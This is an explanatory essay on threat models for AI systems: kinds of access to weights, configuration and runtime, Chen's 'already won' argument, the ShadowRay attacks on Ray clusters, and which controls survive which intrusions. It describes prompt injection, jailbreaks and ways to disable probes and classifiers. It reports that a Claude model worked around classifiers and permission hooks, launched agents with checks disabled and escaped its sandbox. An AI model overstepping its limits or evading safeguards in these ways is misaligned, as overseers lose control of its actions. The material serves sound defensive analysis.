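# Does access to an AI system's internals already bypass its security? What an intruder gains, and how threat models should count it

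## What counts as the inside of an AI system, and what surrounds it

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is one or more models together with the software that puts them to use, such as a chat window, a content filter or a connection to a company's files. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. It matters for security because an intruder can get into one without getting into the other.

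Language models behave differently from one another mostly because each contains a different, very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers against examples, and the final values are the model's weights. Strictly, weights are only one kind of learned number and the full set is called the "parameters", but RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect models from theft, follows common usage and calls the full set the weights. The weights do nothing until a program loads them into memory and combines them with an input. For each request, the program computes new intermediate values, called activations, while the weights stay the same. The system prompt is ordinary text containing the standing instructions that an application's operator places before whatever the user types.

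A threat model sets out what a defender needs to protect and from whom, what the attacker can already do, and which defences the defender relies on. Researchers studying attacks on AI systems often assume that the attacker starts with extensive access, such as a copy of the weights, control of the system prompt, or a way into the memory of the machine that runs the model. A common reply is that an attacker with that much access has already won, so the attack adds nothing. If an attacker can access the weights or the running model, have the other defences already failed?

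"Touch" could mean copying a file, overwriting it or sending questions to the program that uses it, and these usually need different permissions. "The other defences" is also vague, since a deployed system has controls in many places.

### Two invented deployments

In the first deployment, a company with 5,000 staff runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) on its own servers as an assistant for employees. The model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, so its weights fill 140 GB. The company has connected the assistant to an index of its internal documents and to a tool that sends email.

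The second belongs to a developer that trained its own one-trillion-parameter model and keeps the weights secret. The developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests over the internet and get answers back. Each parameter is stored in a single byte, so the weights take up 1 TB. The model has about fourteen times as many parameters as the company's but takes up only about seven times the space, because the developer stores them less precisely.

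The larger size is realistic. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models, the most capable of their time, need terabytes of storage. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the weights of Anthropic's Claude as a single terabyte-sized file.

### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of the company types, "Find our current contract with the courier firm and email a summary to my manager." The request goes through nine stages.

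1. She logs in. The login service establishes who she is and attaches her identity to the request.
2. The request arrives at the gateway, the server that all traffic to the model passes through. The gateway checks that her account may use the assistant, counts the request against her daily limit and sends it on to the right model.
3. An input filter examines her text and blocks it if it matches something the company has decided to keep out. The filter may be a list of rules or a smaller AI model trained for the purpose.
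4. The application puts the system prompt in front of her text. The company's system prompt contains instructions to answer from internal documents and to email nobody outside the firm.
5. The application searches the document index and adds the passages that best match her question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
6. The model processes the combined text. The program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes activations through one layer of the model after another, and arrives at a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the output is complete.
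7. An output filter examines the result before anything else happens to it.
8. The output includes a tool call, a block of text in an agreed format that names the email tool, the recipient and the message. Ordinary software reads this block, checks whether the employee may send such a message, and either sends it or refuses.
9. The system writes the request, the documents it retrieved, the output and the email to a log. In practice logging software makes entries all along the path, but the full record exists only at the end.

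Only stage 6 uses the model's weights, though a filter that is itself a model has its own weights in another file. Stages 4 and 5 shape the model's input using the prompt, stored in a settings file or database, and the documents, stored in the index, both of which are kept outside the weights. By the time the model runs, the instructions, documents and question are combined into a single text. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), published by the security consultancy NCC Group, attributes attacks that insert commands into a model's input to this lack of separation between instructions and data. It therefore recommends placing access controls around the model rather than relying on the model to enforce them.

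People also tend to treat stages 6 and 8 as one. When a model "sends an email", it has only produced text. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), a study of hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by editing weights, notes that a well-formed tool request is not yet an action, and that whether it becomes one depends on how the receiving software reads, authorises and carries it out. An attacker who controls everything the model writes still has to get past the check in stage 8, if the company has built one.

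When the developer hosts the model, a request's path runs through two organisations. The customer's software identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string, instead of an employee's login. The customer writes the system prompt, retrieves its own documents and runs its own tools. The developer operates the gateway, the filters and the model. Both keep logs. An intruder in the customer's systems therefore starts with access to different parts of the path than an intruder in the developer's systems.

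### Five kinds of access

*ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, treats access to a model as a range, with indirect use through a product near one end and full knowledge of the internals at the other. A range is a reasonable first picture, but it suggests that each level of access includes the levels below it, which is often untrue. It is more accurate to divide access into five separate kinds.

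| Kind of access | What its holder can do | Usual holders at the company | Usual holders at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Send the model inputs and read its outputs | All 5,000 staff, through the assistant | Paying customers, and staff who test the model |
| Configuration | Change the system prompt, the filters, the connected tools or the routing (the rules for which model answers which request) | The team that maintains the assistant | Customers, for their own prompts and tools; the developer's engineers, for filters and routing |
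| Weight-read | Copy the weights | Server administrators, and anyone at all who downloads the public original | A few engineers, and the software accounts that load the model onto servers |
| Weight-write | Replace or alter the weights that the service loads | Administrators who install new versions; before them, the model's publisher | Staff and release software that put new versions into service |
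| Runtime | Read or change the memory of the process that runs the model | Administrators of the servers | Administrators of the servers, and engineers who debug them |

These kinds of access differ in what they let a person see or change. A model computes y = f(x, W), where x is the full text that goes into the model, W is the weights and y is the output. Someone with inference access chooses part of x and sees the resulting y, but never sees W. Someone with configuration access controls the standing part of x for every user and what happens to y afterwards, but does not change W. Someone who copies W can compute f on any sufficiently large machine, but learns nothing about the x that other people send to the original service. Someone who overwrites W changes the answers everyone gets, but may never see any of them.

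A person or program can have the power to read, change or run a model without having the other two. The developer's customers can run the model but cannot copy its weights. A backup operator might be able to copy the 1 TB weights file without having an account on the service or hardware that could run the model. An automated release account might have permission to upload new weights but not to download the current ones. RAND observes that most uses of a model's weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so a developer can let many people and programs use the weights through interfaces that make copying hard.

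Tanveer builds a threat model along these lines, giving the attacker a lot of power over the model and almost none over the system around it. The attacker can read and write the full weight file, either as a malicious maintainer or by hijacking a publishing account or intercepting the download between a mirror site and the user. But the attacker has no runtime access, so cannot observe the victim's queries, the outputs or the hidden states (activations).

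Commercial services already let customers separate access to a model from control of what surrounds it. Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and its customers assign their staff to roles with different permissions. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI RBAC roles* (RBAC is role-based access control), one role can run a model but cannot manage deployments or copy keys, while another can manage deployments and keys but cannot run a model. According to Microsoft's *Configuring RBAC for Azure OpenAI identities*, a role that can deploy a custom version of a model, with weights adjusted by additional training, still cannot create a customised content filter. Under Microsoft's *Role-based access control*, an account with only the role for running a model cannot look through stored completions, the saved outputs of earlier requests.

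Someone in the role that manages keys cannot make inference calls under their own Microsoft identity, but a key is also a credential, so they could probably copy one and use it to run the model. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, which means gaining a power that one did not already hold. Because it takes an extra step that a defender can block or at least notice, a threat model should list managing keys and running the model separately, even where it is easy to get from one to the other.

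MITRE notes that some file formats, including GGUF, store templates and embedded system instructions in the same file as the weights. Anyone who can replace such a file can also change some of the text that surrounds a user's question, without altering any weights. Write access to the weights then includes some configuration access. Reading configuration gives an intruder less power than changing it, and MITRE accordingly lists extracting a system prompt and modifying the logic that builds prompts as separate techniques.

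Runtime access comes closest to including the other kinds of access, because a model's weights, the user's text and the activations must all be in memory while it runs. But the developer's 1 TB model is too large for one processor, so the developer splits it across many, and an intruder in one machine's memory finds only the portion of the weights loaded there. A change made in memory lasts only until the process restarts, while a change to the stored file persists. A debugging tool that displays activations may not let its user alter them.

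### Why the same access is worth different amounts

What an intruder gains from any of these powers depends on what else the intruder could already get and on what the system is connected to. A copy of the company's 140 GB of weights is worth almost nothing, since anyone can download the same file. RAND leaves published models out of its recommendations because securing particular copies of them no longer has any value. Running the public model also gains an intruder little. As NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out, people can run open weights on their own computers, out of sight of the model's maker. (If the company had trained the model further on its own records, the altered weights would not be public and might contain some of the records' contents.) The company's valuable assets are outside the model, in the document index and an email tool that sends messages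 in the firm's name, so configuration access there could matter far more than weight-read access. At the developer, the order is nearly reversed. The 1 TB file is the product, nobody outside can download it, and a thief with a copy could run the model without paying for it or passing through the developer's filters, while the customers' documents and tools are mostly on the customers' own machines. Weight-write access is serious in both places, because even a company using a public model needs its copy to be the one it meant to install.

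## The argument that an intruder with internal access has already won

The reply comes from ordinary software security. Raymond Chen, an engineer who has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than thirty years, has made the argument many times on his blog. He labels his examples with a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, spoken by a character whose escape plan would only have worked from the other side of a locked spaceship door.

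In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) describes a report that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by editing the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. This was true, but only an administrator can edit those entries, which exist so that administrators can set the security policy. Chen compares the report to films in which a hero sneaks into the enemy base and turns off the shields, where the flaw is in whatever should have guarded the switch rather than in the shields.

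In a February 2010 post with the same title, Chen applies this reasoning to a real bug. A driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has a programming error that only an administrator can trigger. Chen agrees that Microsoft should fix the error but denies that it is a security bug, since an administrator can already do anything to the machine by simpler means.

Another of Chen's cases is closer to an attack on a running AI model. In a January 2024 post, he discusses a demonstration that an attacker could take over a program by overwriting one value in its memory. The demonstration began by opening the program with full rights to change that memory. Anyone with those rights can make the program do what they like, so it hardly matters which value they overwrite. Chen says that if the attacker got the rights through another flaw, that flaw is the vulnerability.

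One person defended such a report by saying that administrator rights are trivial to obtain and that nearly all malware gets them early. Chen answered in *Reporting on what you could do* that the attacker had still only gone "from administrator to… administrator" and could disable any defence the program added.

### The lines Microsoft undertakes to defend

Microsoft has written this reasoning into policy. Its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of parts of a system with different levels of trust. Microsoft normally issues a security update only if a flaw violates the purpose of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Its list of boundaries includes the separation between an ordinary user's program and the kernel, but not the one between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because administrators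 can turn off security features and uninstall updates anyway. A separate Microsoft severity scale classifies flaws that only administrators can exploit as reliability problems, with no security concern "by definition".

But Microsoft chose the definition and has changed it. In October 2024 it added a boundary around enclaves, which are protected areas of memory that outside code must not be able to read or alter. In May 2026 it added a feature whose stated goal is to stop an attacker with administrator powers from exporting a protected cryptographic key in readable form. A bug that let an administrator do this would now count as a security bug. Whether an administrator has "already won" therefore depends on how the system is built.

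Gabriel Landau, writing for the security company Elastic, sees a conflict in Microsoft's policy even for the main kernel. Microsoft says the line between administrator and kernel is not a security boundary, yet it has built several defences between the two, including a check that drivers carry a valid signature and a blocklist of drivers with known flaws.

### The argument as a condition on powers

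In *Creating an object on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2017), Chen judges a report by asking who the attacker is, who the victim is and what the attacker has gained. We can write the last question as a condition. Let P be the set of powers the attacker held before the attack and Q the set held afterwards. The attack matters only if

Q \ P ≠ ∅,

that is, only if Q contains at least one power that P lacks.

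In the driver bug example, an administrator's P includes changing any file, installing drivers and switching off protections. Exploiting the bug lets the administrator run code in the kernel, but Microsoft regards that as already within an administrator's reach, so Q \ P is empty. If an ordinary user could trigger the same bug, P would cover only that user's own files and programs, and Q \ P would include control of the whole machine.

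An attack can meet the condition without being serious. The 2017 report described a series of clicks in Task Manager, a Windows utility, that started a program with administrator powers without the usual confirmation prompt. Malware without those powers could not complete the clicks, because Windows stops low-privilege programs from operating the windows of high-privilege ones. It could only leave an extra copy of Task Manager open for the user to close.

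P also has to include whatever the attacker could do by an easier route. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this point about adversarial examples in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads them. A common example was a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car's vision model. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who can reach the sign could knock it over. They asked researchers who claim a security motive to specify the attacker's goals and abilities, and to consider whether a simpler attack would work.

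Pointing to a simpler attack is a good objection to a lot of attack research, but it works only if the simpler attack achieves the same thing. Drivers will report a fallen stop sign, whereas a subtly altered one might stay up for weeks. Knocking the sign over is therefore not equivalent for an attacker who cares about that difference.

### Partial access, and gains that a short list of powers leaves out

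On a traditional Windows machine, the single role of "Administrator" has nearly every power. Access to an AI system is usually more divided. The backup operator at the invented developer, for example, can copy the weights file but cannot change it. Suppose a flaw lets him overwrite the copy that the service loads. His access before using the flaw (P) let him read the weights, and his access afterward (Q) also lets him write them, so he can now change the answers that every customer receives. The claim that he had already won is false, because having one kind of internal access does not mean having all of them.

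The claim is much stronger when the intruder is an administrator who can already replace the stored weights and restart the service. An elaborate way of editing the running model gives her little more unless its effects last longer, are harder to notice or reach more people than those of replacing the file.

Those exceptions matter because a short list of powers tends to leave them out. "Can run code" could mean running it once on one machine in full view, or running it unseen on a thousand machines for a year. It is safer to record each power with its target, its duration and the chance that someone will notice. An analyst can then count a change in any of these as a gain for the attacker, even when the basic action stays the same.

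The security company SafeBreach has used such a gain to argue against Microsoft's policy. According to SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw*, SafeBreach researchers found that an attacker with administrator rights could return parts of the kernel to older versions. SafeBreach argued that this makes custom rootkits possible, which hide an intruder deep in the system and can disable its security controls. Microsoft can fairly answer that an administrator can switch off those controls openly, but someone may notice that and miss a rootkit.

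### Ray and the boundary that existed on paper

A software maker can also rely on a security boundary that it describes in its documentation but that many users never set up. This happened with Ray, an open-source framework for running AI training and other work across a cluster of connected computers. In late 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Its maker, Anyscale, fixed four and disputed the fifth (CVE-2023-48022), which was that Ray's interface for submitting jobs had no login. Anyone who could reach the interface over a network could run any program on the cluster.

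Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) gives a clear version of Chen's argument. Ray is built to run whatever code its users send it. Anyone who can send requests to its dashboard, the web page for managing the cluster, can already use it to run code, so a bug that lets them do so gives them "no additional privilege". Anyscale placed the security boundary outside the cluster and told users to block access from untrusted machines, including any on the public internet. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and secure their networks less carefully. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

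For an employee inside a well-protected network, P and Q are the same. For a stranger on the internet, the argument holds only if the owner has blocked outside access. Otherwise, a stranger who could only send a message gains the power to run programs on someone else's expensive computers. Oligo Security, which sells security software, found that the dashboard in many deployment templates accepted connections on every network interface, and that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged this. If so, the project's instructions helped users break the assumption behind its security argument, that outside access is blocked.

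In March 2024 Oligo reported that it had found hundreds of such clusters already compromised, with the earliest trace of an intruder dating from 5 September 2023. Most of them held cryptocurrency miners, which use a victim's processors to earn money for the attacker, or programs that gave the attacker remote control. Oligo also saw evidence that attackers had taken password hashes, and found exposed database passwords, private login keys and credentials for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack accounts.

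The scale is less certain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers that were open to the internet, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March. Both counts could be right if Oligo counted every machine inside each cluster and Censys counted only the dashboards, but Oligo doesn't explain its count that way. Oligo also valued the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" at almost a billion dollars, when renting one machine could cost up to $858,480 a year. That is a rough value for what attackers could have reached, not an estimate of losses.

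Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and, in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to outsiders. But the catalogue had marked the flaw as disputed, and Oligo says many scanning tools ignore entries with that mark. This made a warning less likely to reach owners with no barrier around their clusters, who needed it most.

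A second wave followed with different attackers. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, also published by Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, but they had confirmed only some of these as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They also describe the growth inconsistently, once as a rise from "a few thousand" and once as tenfold.

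They give much firmer detail on what the intruders did once they could run a job:

- They scheduled a task that downloaded and ran their program again every fifteen minutes, so deleting it once did not remove them.
- They gave their miners the names of ordinary system processes and kept processor use to about 60%. On one cluster the dashboard showed no use of the graphics processors while a miner was running on them.
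- They used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster, then used captured clusters to search for and attack others.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere was connected to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets.

The attackers could do all of this because they could run a job, so in a narrow sense they had these powers as soon as they reached the dashboard. But an owner whose threat model listed only "can run a job" would have badly underestimated them.

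Anyscale then partly changed its position. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced a built-in login on the company's behalf and described it as filling in a missing layer of Ray's security. Clients and machines authenticate with a token, a shared secret string. Users at first had to turn this on themselves, but according to Ray's documentation, it is the default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Ray's *Security* page still places responsibility for isolation outside the cluster and presents the token as an additional measure. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified in August 2026, still marks the flaw as disputed.

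Anyscale was right about what its software was designed to do, but its argument was a much weaker guide to what attackers would gain. P has to describe the powers an attacker starts with in the system as people actually deploy it.

### Model files that count as programs

Several machine-learning projects set a similar security boundary for the model files that people load. Some of these files can contain executable code as well as weights. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Opening a malicious pickle file can run the code inside it.

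The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, treats using an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. It advises users to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The security policy (*SECURITY.md*) for PyTorch, another widely used framework, also treats models as programs, and the project does not count the risks listed in its secure-use guide as vulnerabilities. The *SECURITY.md* for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, tells users always to isolate untrusted models.

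Under these policies, someone who opens a stranger's model without a sandbox has already given the stranger the power to run code. In the invented company, an intruder who replaces the 140 GB file before the company downloads it might gain control of the server as well as the model's answers, depending on the file format and the program that loads it. The people who download the file may think of it as data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, discusses a code-injection flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks, as an example of a common weakness in formats that package data with code.

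A project can change what counts as a vulnerability by making a promise, as PyTorch did. GitLab's *PyTorch* page includes an advisory about the component that lets PyTorch processes on different machines call one another. The advisory was withdrawn because it described "known functionality". But PyTorch also offers a restricted setting for loading files, called "weights_only". OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, that could let a malicious file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with that setting on. A user who chose the setting had not agreed to run a stranger's code, so a file that ran code anyway would give an attacker a power they were not supposed to have.

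### Defence in depth and what it costs

Even when an intruder is inside, a defender can try to limit the damage. Security engineers place further defences behind the first in case it fails, a practice they call defence in depth. When a reader raised the idea under his 2024 post, Chen agreed that Windows has many such secondary defences, and added that Microsoft still deals with the underlying flaw. One such defence places the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses in memory, so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which address to target. Microsoft does not by default issue security updates for ways around these defences, reasoning that an attacker would also need a way through a real boundary.

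A second defence is worth about r × s × L a year, where r is the chance that an intruder gets past the first defence in a year, s is the share of the resulting loss that the second defence prevents, and L is the expected loss from such an intrusion. With invented figures of a 2% chance of intrusion, a $5 million loss and a defence that prevents half of it, the defence is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $50,000 a year. It would make sense to pay $20,000 a year for it, but not $80,000.

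Investigating such reports takes staff time. In a December 2010 post, Chen describes a report with no apparent merit that took Microsoft's security team five days to resolve because they had to check every supported version of Windows. In *Resolving security issues sometimes involves its own degree of managing people's egos* (2019), he recalls that Microsoft once fixed a problem that seemed to require administrator rights because it could not rule out an attack without them. The same person later sent another report of a problem that required administrator rights and suggested that Microsoft might turn it into a real vulnerability too.

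Ray's new login also burdens users, because every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token. The tokens do not expire, and Ray sends them in plain text unless the user encrypts the connection. Anyscale's original worry also has some merit, since a company that sees a login page may become less careful about its network.

Chen's objection applies most strongly when the intruder can already switch off the second defence. Then s is close to zero, and the defence is worth almost nothing against that intruder, even if it takes few resources. Microsoft's own list includes an example, Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature meant to protect a customer's virtual computer from a malicious administrator of the physical machine it runs on. The feature depends on that administrator being unable to compromise the kernel. Microsoft does not commit to preventing that,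 so it does not commit to fixing ways around the feature either.

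## Which controls are part of the model and which stand outside it

Whether an intruder can switch off a defence depends largely on where it runs. When an AI service refuses a harmful request, the refusal might come from the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt, or a separate program that blocked the request before the model processed it. The user may see the same message in each case. But an intruder who alters the weights can remove the trained refusal, while the separate program keeps blocking the same requests.

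### Controls that depend on the model's own behaviour

Developers train a model to refuse some requests by adjusting its weights until it declines similar examples. The refusal is therefore stored in the same weights that let the model write and reason, not in a separate file or line of code that someone could delete. To change it for every user, someone has to replace or alter the weights that the service loads, though anyone with a copy of the weights can retrain that copy. Someone who can only send inputs has to look for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model complies anyway.

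The system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in the company's own tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's handling of these requests. So some of the refusals that a chat user sees depend on text that a person with configuration access could delete.

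Rules in a system prompt are weak even when nobody has tampered with them, because only the model enforces them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The advice appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of its 2025 list for language-model applications. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt contains a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who extracts the prompt learns the limit, but OWASP regards the leak as a smaller problem than the bank's reliance on the model to enforce it. If the payment software checks each transfer against the limit, it will block a $50,000 transfer even when a customer has persuaded the chatbot to request one.

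OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition of the list. According to Vectra AI's *LLM security* (2026), a security vendor's guide, the new edition renames this entry "Hidden Context Exposure" and widens it to all hidden context, including retrieved policy text and the descriptions of tools that an application gives the model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice and explains why the weakness is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, an NCSC technical director. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will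 read, such as a hidden line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate. Programmers can't use the same fix here, because nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that developers can reduce this risk but not remove it. He tells designers to assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model may be able to use every tool the model can call. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant at the invented company would lose access to the internal documents while reading an email from a stranger. It then couldn't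 check a supplier's email against the contract, which an employee may want it to do. He says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

In interim advice on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) issued on 20 August 2026, the NCSC also told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is still writing the formal guidance that will replace this advice.

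### Classifiers and activation detectors

Many services add a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "allow" and "block". Vectra AI distinguishes filters inside the application from filters in the network path in front of it. Someone who controls the application can skip a filter inside it, while a filter in the network path cannot inspect calls that stay within the application. A developer can also run the classifier as a separate service, on its own machine and with its own weights, so that changing the main model's weights does not change the classifier. The staff who maintain the service, or an intruder with their configuration access, can still change the classifier's threshold or turn it off.

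An activation detector, often called a probe, uses the model's activations instead of its text. In its simplest form it computes

s = w · h + b,

where h is a list of activations from one layer of the model, and w and b are numbers learned from examples of harmful and harmless requests. It flags a request when s exceeds a threshold. This costs very little, because the model has to compute h anyway.

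A probe naturally belongs in the process that runs the model, because the activations are there. An intruder who can change that process's memory can set every score to zero. Moving the probe to another machine would not help, because the compromised process would still supply the activations. Altering the model's weights can also defeat a probe, because its parameters w and b were fitted to the original model's activations, and a retrained model may represent the same request differently.

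Anthropic uses a probe and a classifier to block harmful cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1. The probe screens all traffic and escalates anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the escalated traffic, and the system combines both outputs to decide whether to block the conversation. This saves a lot of compute. If a service handled a million requests a day and its probe escalated 2%, the classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, would have to process only 20,000.

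The classifier receives only the requests that the probe flags. If the probe flags 98% of harmful requests and the classifier blocks 95% of those, the pair blocks 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of harmful requests. If an intruder forces the probe's score to zero, the pair blocks nothing, even though the classifier runs on another machine and still works as before. A developer could reduce this dependence by also sending the classifier a random 1% of all traffic. The classifier would then have about a 99% chance of checking at least one of 500 harmful requests.

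### One set of weights behind two products

Anthropic's releases of 1 September 2026 show how much can depend on controls outside the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to the public, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If W is the new model's weights and V is the older model's, then on those interfaces

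Fable(x) = f(x, W) when the classifiers allow x, and f(x, V) when they flag it.

Two earlier Anthropic releases from June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) to Opus 4.8.

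The difference in what users can do is large, at least on Anthropic's own tests. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. In a test on flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, it produced complete attacks in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic reports no separate results for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired consistently across all these tests, making its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

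The Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox and other secondary defences, so 98% is not the success rate to expect against a real browser. The requests were also plainly about hacking, and a disguised request might be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic describes getting past its safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

Even so, the example shows that a safeguard can be part of the endpoint, the address where customers send requests, rather than part of the weights. An intruder who could change Anthropic's routing, or add an account to the list of vetted users, might get Mythos 5.1's abilities without accessing the weights. A thief who copied the weights would get a model without either product's classifiers or the fallback to Opus 4.8.

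A stolen copy of a model would still have its trained-in refusals, at least until the thief removed them. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models did, despite its looser external safeguards. But developers may also keep versions that lack this training. Anthropic's evaluations, for example, used a "helpful-only" variant of the model, which has no safeguards. A thief who stole such a variant would have no refusals to remove, so a threat model should list it separately from the weights of the released model.

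Keeping the safeguard outside the weights also lets a developer offer the same model in other ways. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, but it doesn't give them direct access to the model. The developer can also adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Fable 5.1's safeguards let users look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic thinks searches of compiled programs are more often done for offensive purposes. The company accepts that the safeguards will block some harmless work.

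### Controls in ordinary software

The gateway enforces logins and rate limits, and its administrators can change them. These controls apply however the model behaves, but a copy of the model can make them less useful, even on the original service. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends monitoring, rate limits and access control against attacks through a model's input, but makes an exception for attackers who can use the same or a similar model. If an attacker needs 20,000 attempts to find a jailbreak and the gateway allows 200 requests a day, the search would take 100 days and leave 20,000 entries in the log. With a copy, the attacker can search privately and send the service only the wording that worked. Anyone can already do this with the invented company's public model, though the company's system prompt and filters may block some of what works on a bare copy.

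Permission checks on documents and tools are stronger because they need not depend on the model's reasoning. When the company's assistant requests a salary file for an employee, the document store can check whether that employee may read it, using permissions set by the store's administrators. The check works the same way whether the request came from a confused model, a changed system prompt or altered weights. OWASP says such checks should be auditable and deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same decision.

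This works only if the store checks the employee's permissions. Some applications instead give the assistant one account that can read everything, and rely on the model to withhold what the employee isn't allowed to see. An intruder who finds that account's password in a settings file or in memory can read everything without going through the model.

A model can also get around a check that runs in ordinary software. When Anthropic monitored its internal use, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are small programs that check an agent's actions. In very rare cases, the model started further agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. Still, if an agent can choose the settings of the programs it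 starts, the permission check has to run somewhere those settings cannot affect it.

Network administrators control the rules that determine which machines may connect to one another. A server that cannot connect to the internet cannot send data there, whatever text the model produces. SC Media UK reports that the NCSC's August advice was to deny agents all connections by default and allow only the necessary ones, and to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. These barriers can have flaws, however. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

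Logs and account bans mostly work after an attack has begun. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one early. Vectra AI points out that a filter's log shows what it blocked and almost nothing about what it missed. It also reports that the NCSC wants logs protected from modification and deletion, which means keeping them where an intruder on the model's server cannot edit them. Someone whose account is banned may have another.

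### Which access defeats which control

Each column of the table covers an intruder who has only one kind of access. The weight-read column describes the copied model, since copying a file leaves the original service unchanged.

| Control | Inference | Configuration | Weight-read (on the copy) | Weight-write | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusal | Weakened by jailbreaks | Weakened by a new system prompt | Removable | Removable | Removable |
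| System-prompt rule | Weakened by prompt injection | Removable | Absent | Model may stop following it | Removable |
| Separate classifier service | Weakened by disguised requests | Removable | Absent | Holds | Holds for customers' traffic only |
| Activation detector in the model's process | Weakened by disguised requests | Removable if the settings control it | Absent | May stop working | Removable |
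| Login and rate limits | Hold | Removable if the settings include the gateway | Absent | Hold | Bypassed |
| Permission check in the document store | Holds | Holds unless the settings expose its credentials | Holds | Holds | Holds unless its credentials are in memory |
| Network rules | Hold | Hold | Absent | Hold | Hold |
| Logs and account bans | Hold | Removable if the settings include logging | Absent | Hold | Bypassed in part |

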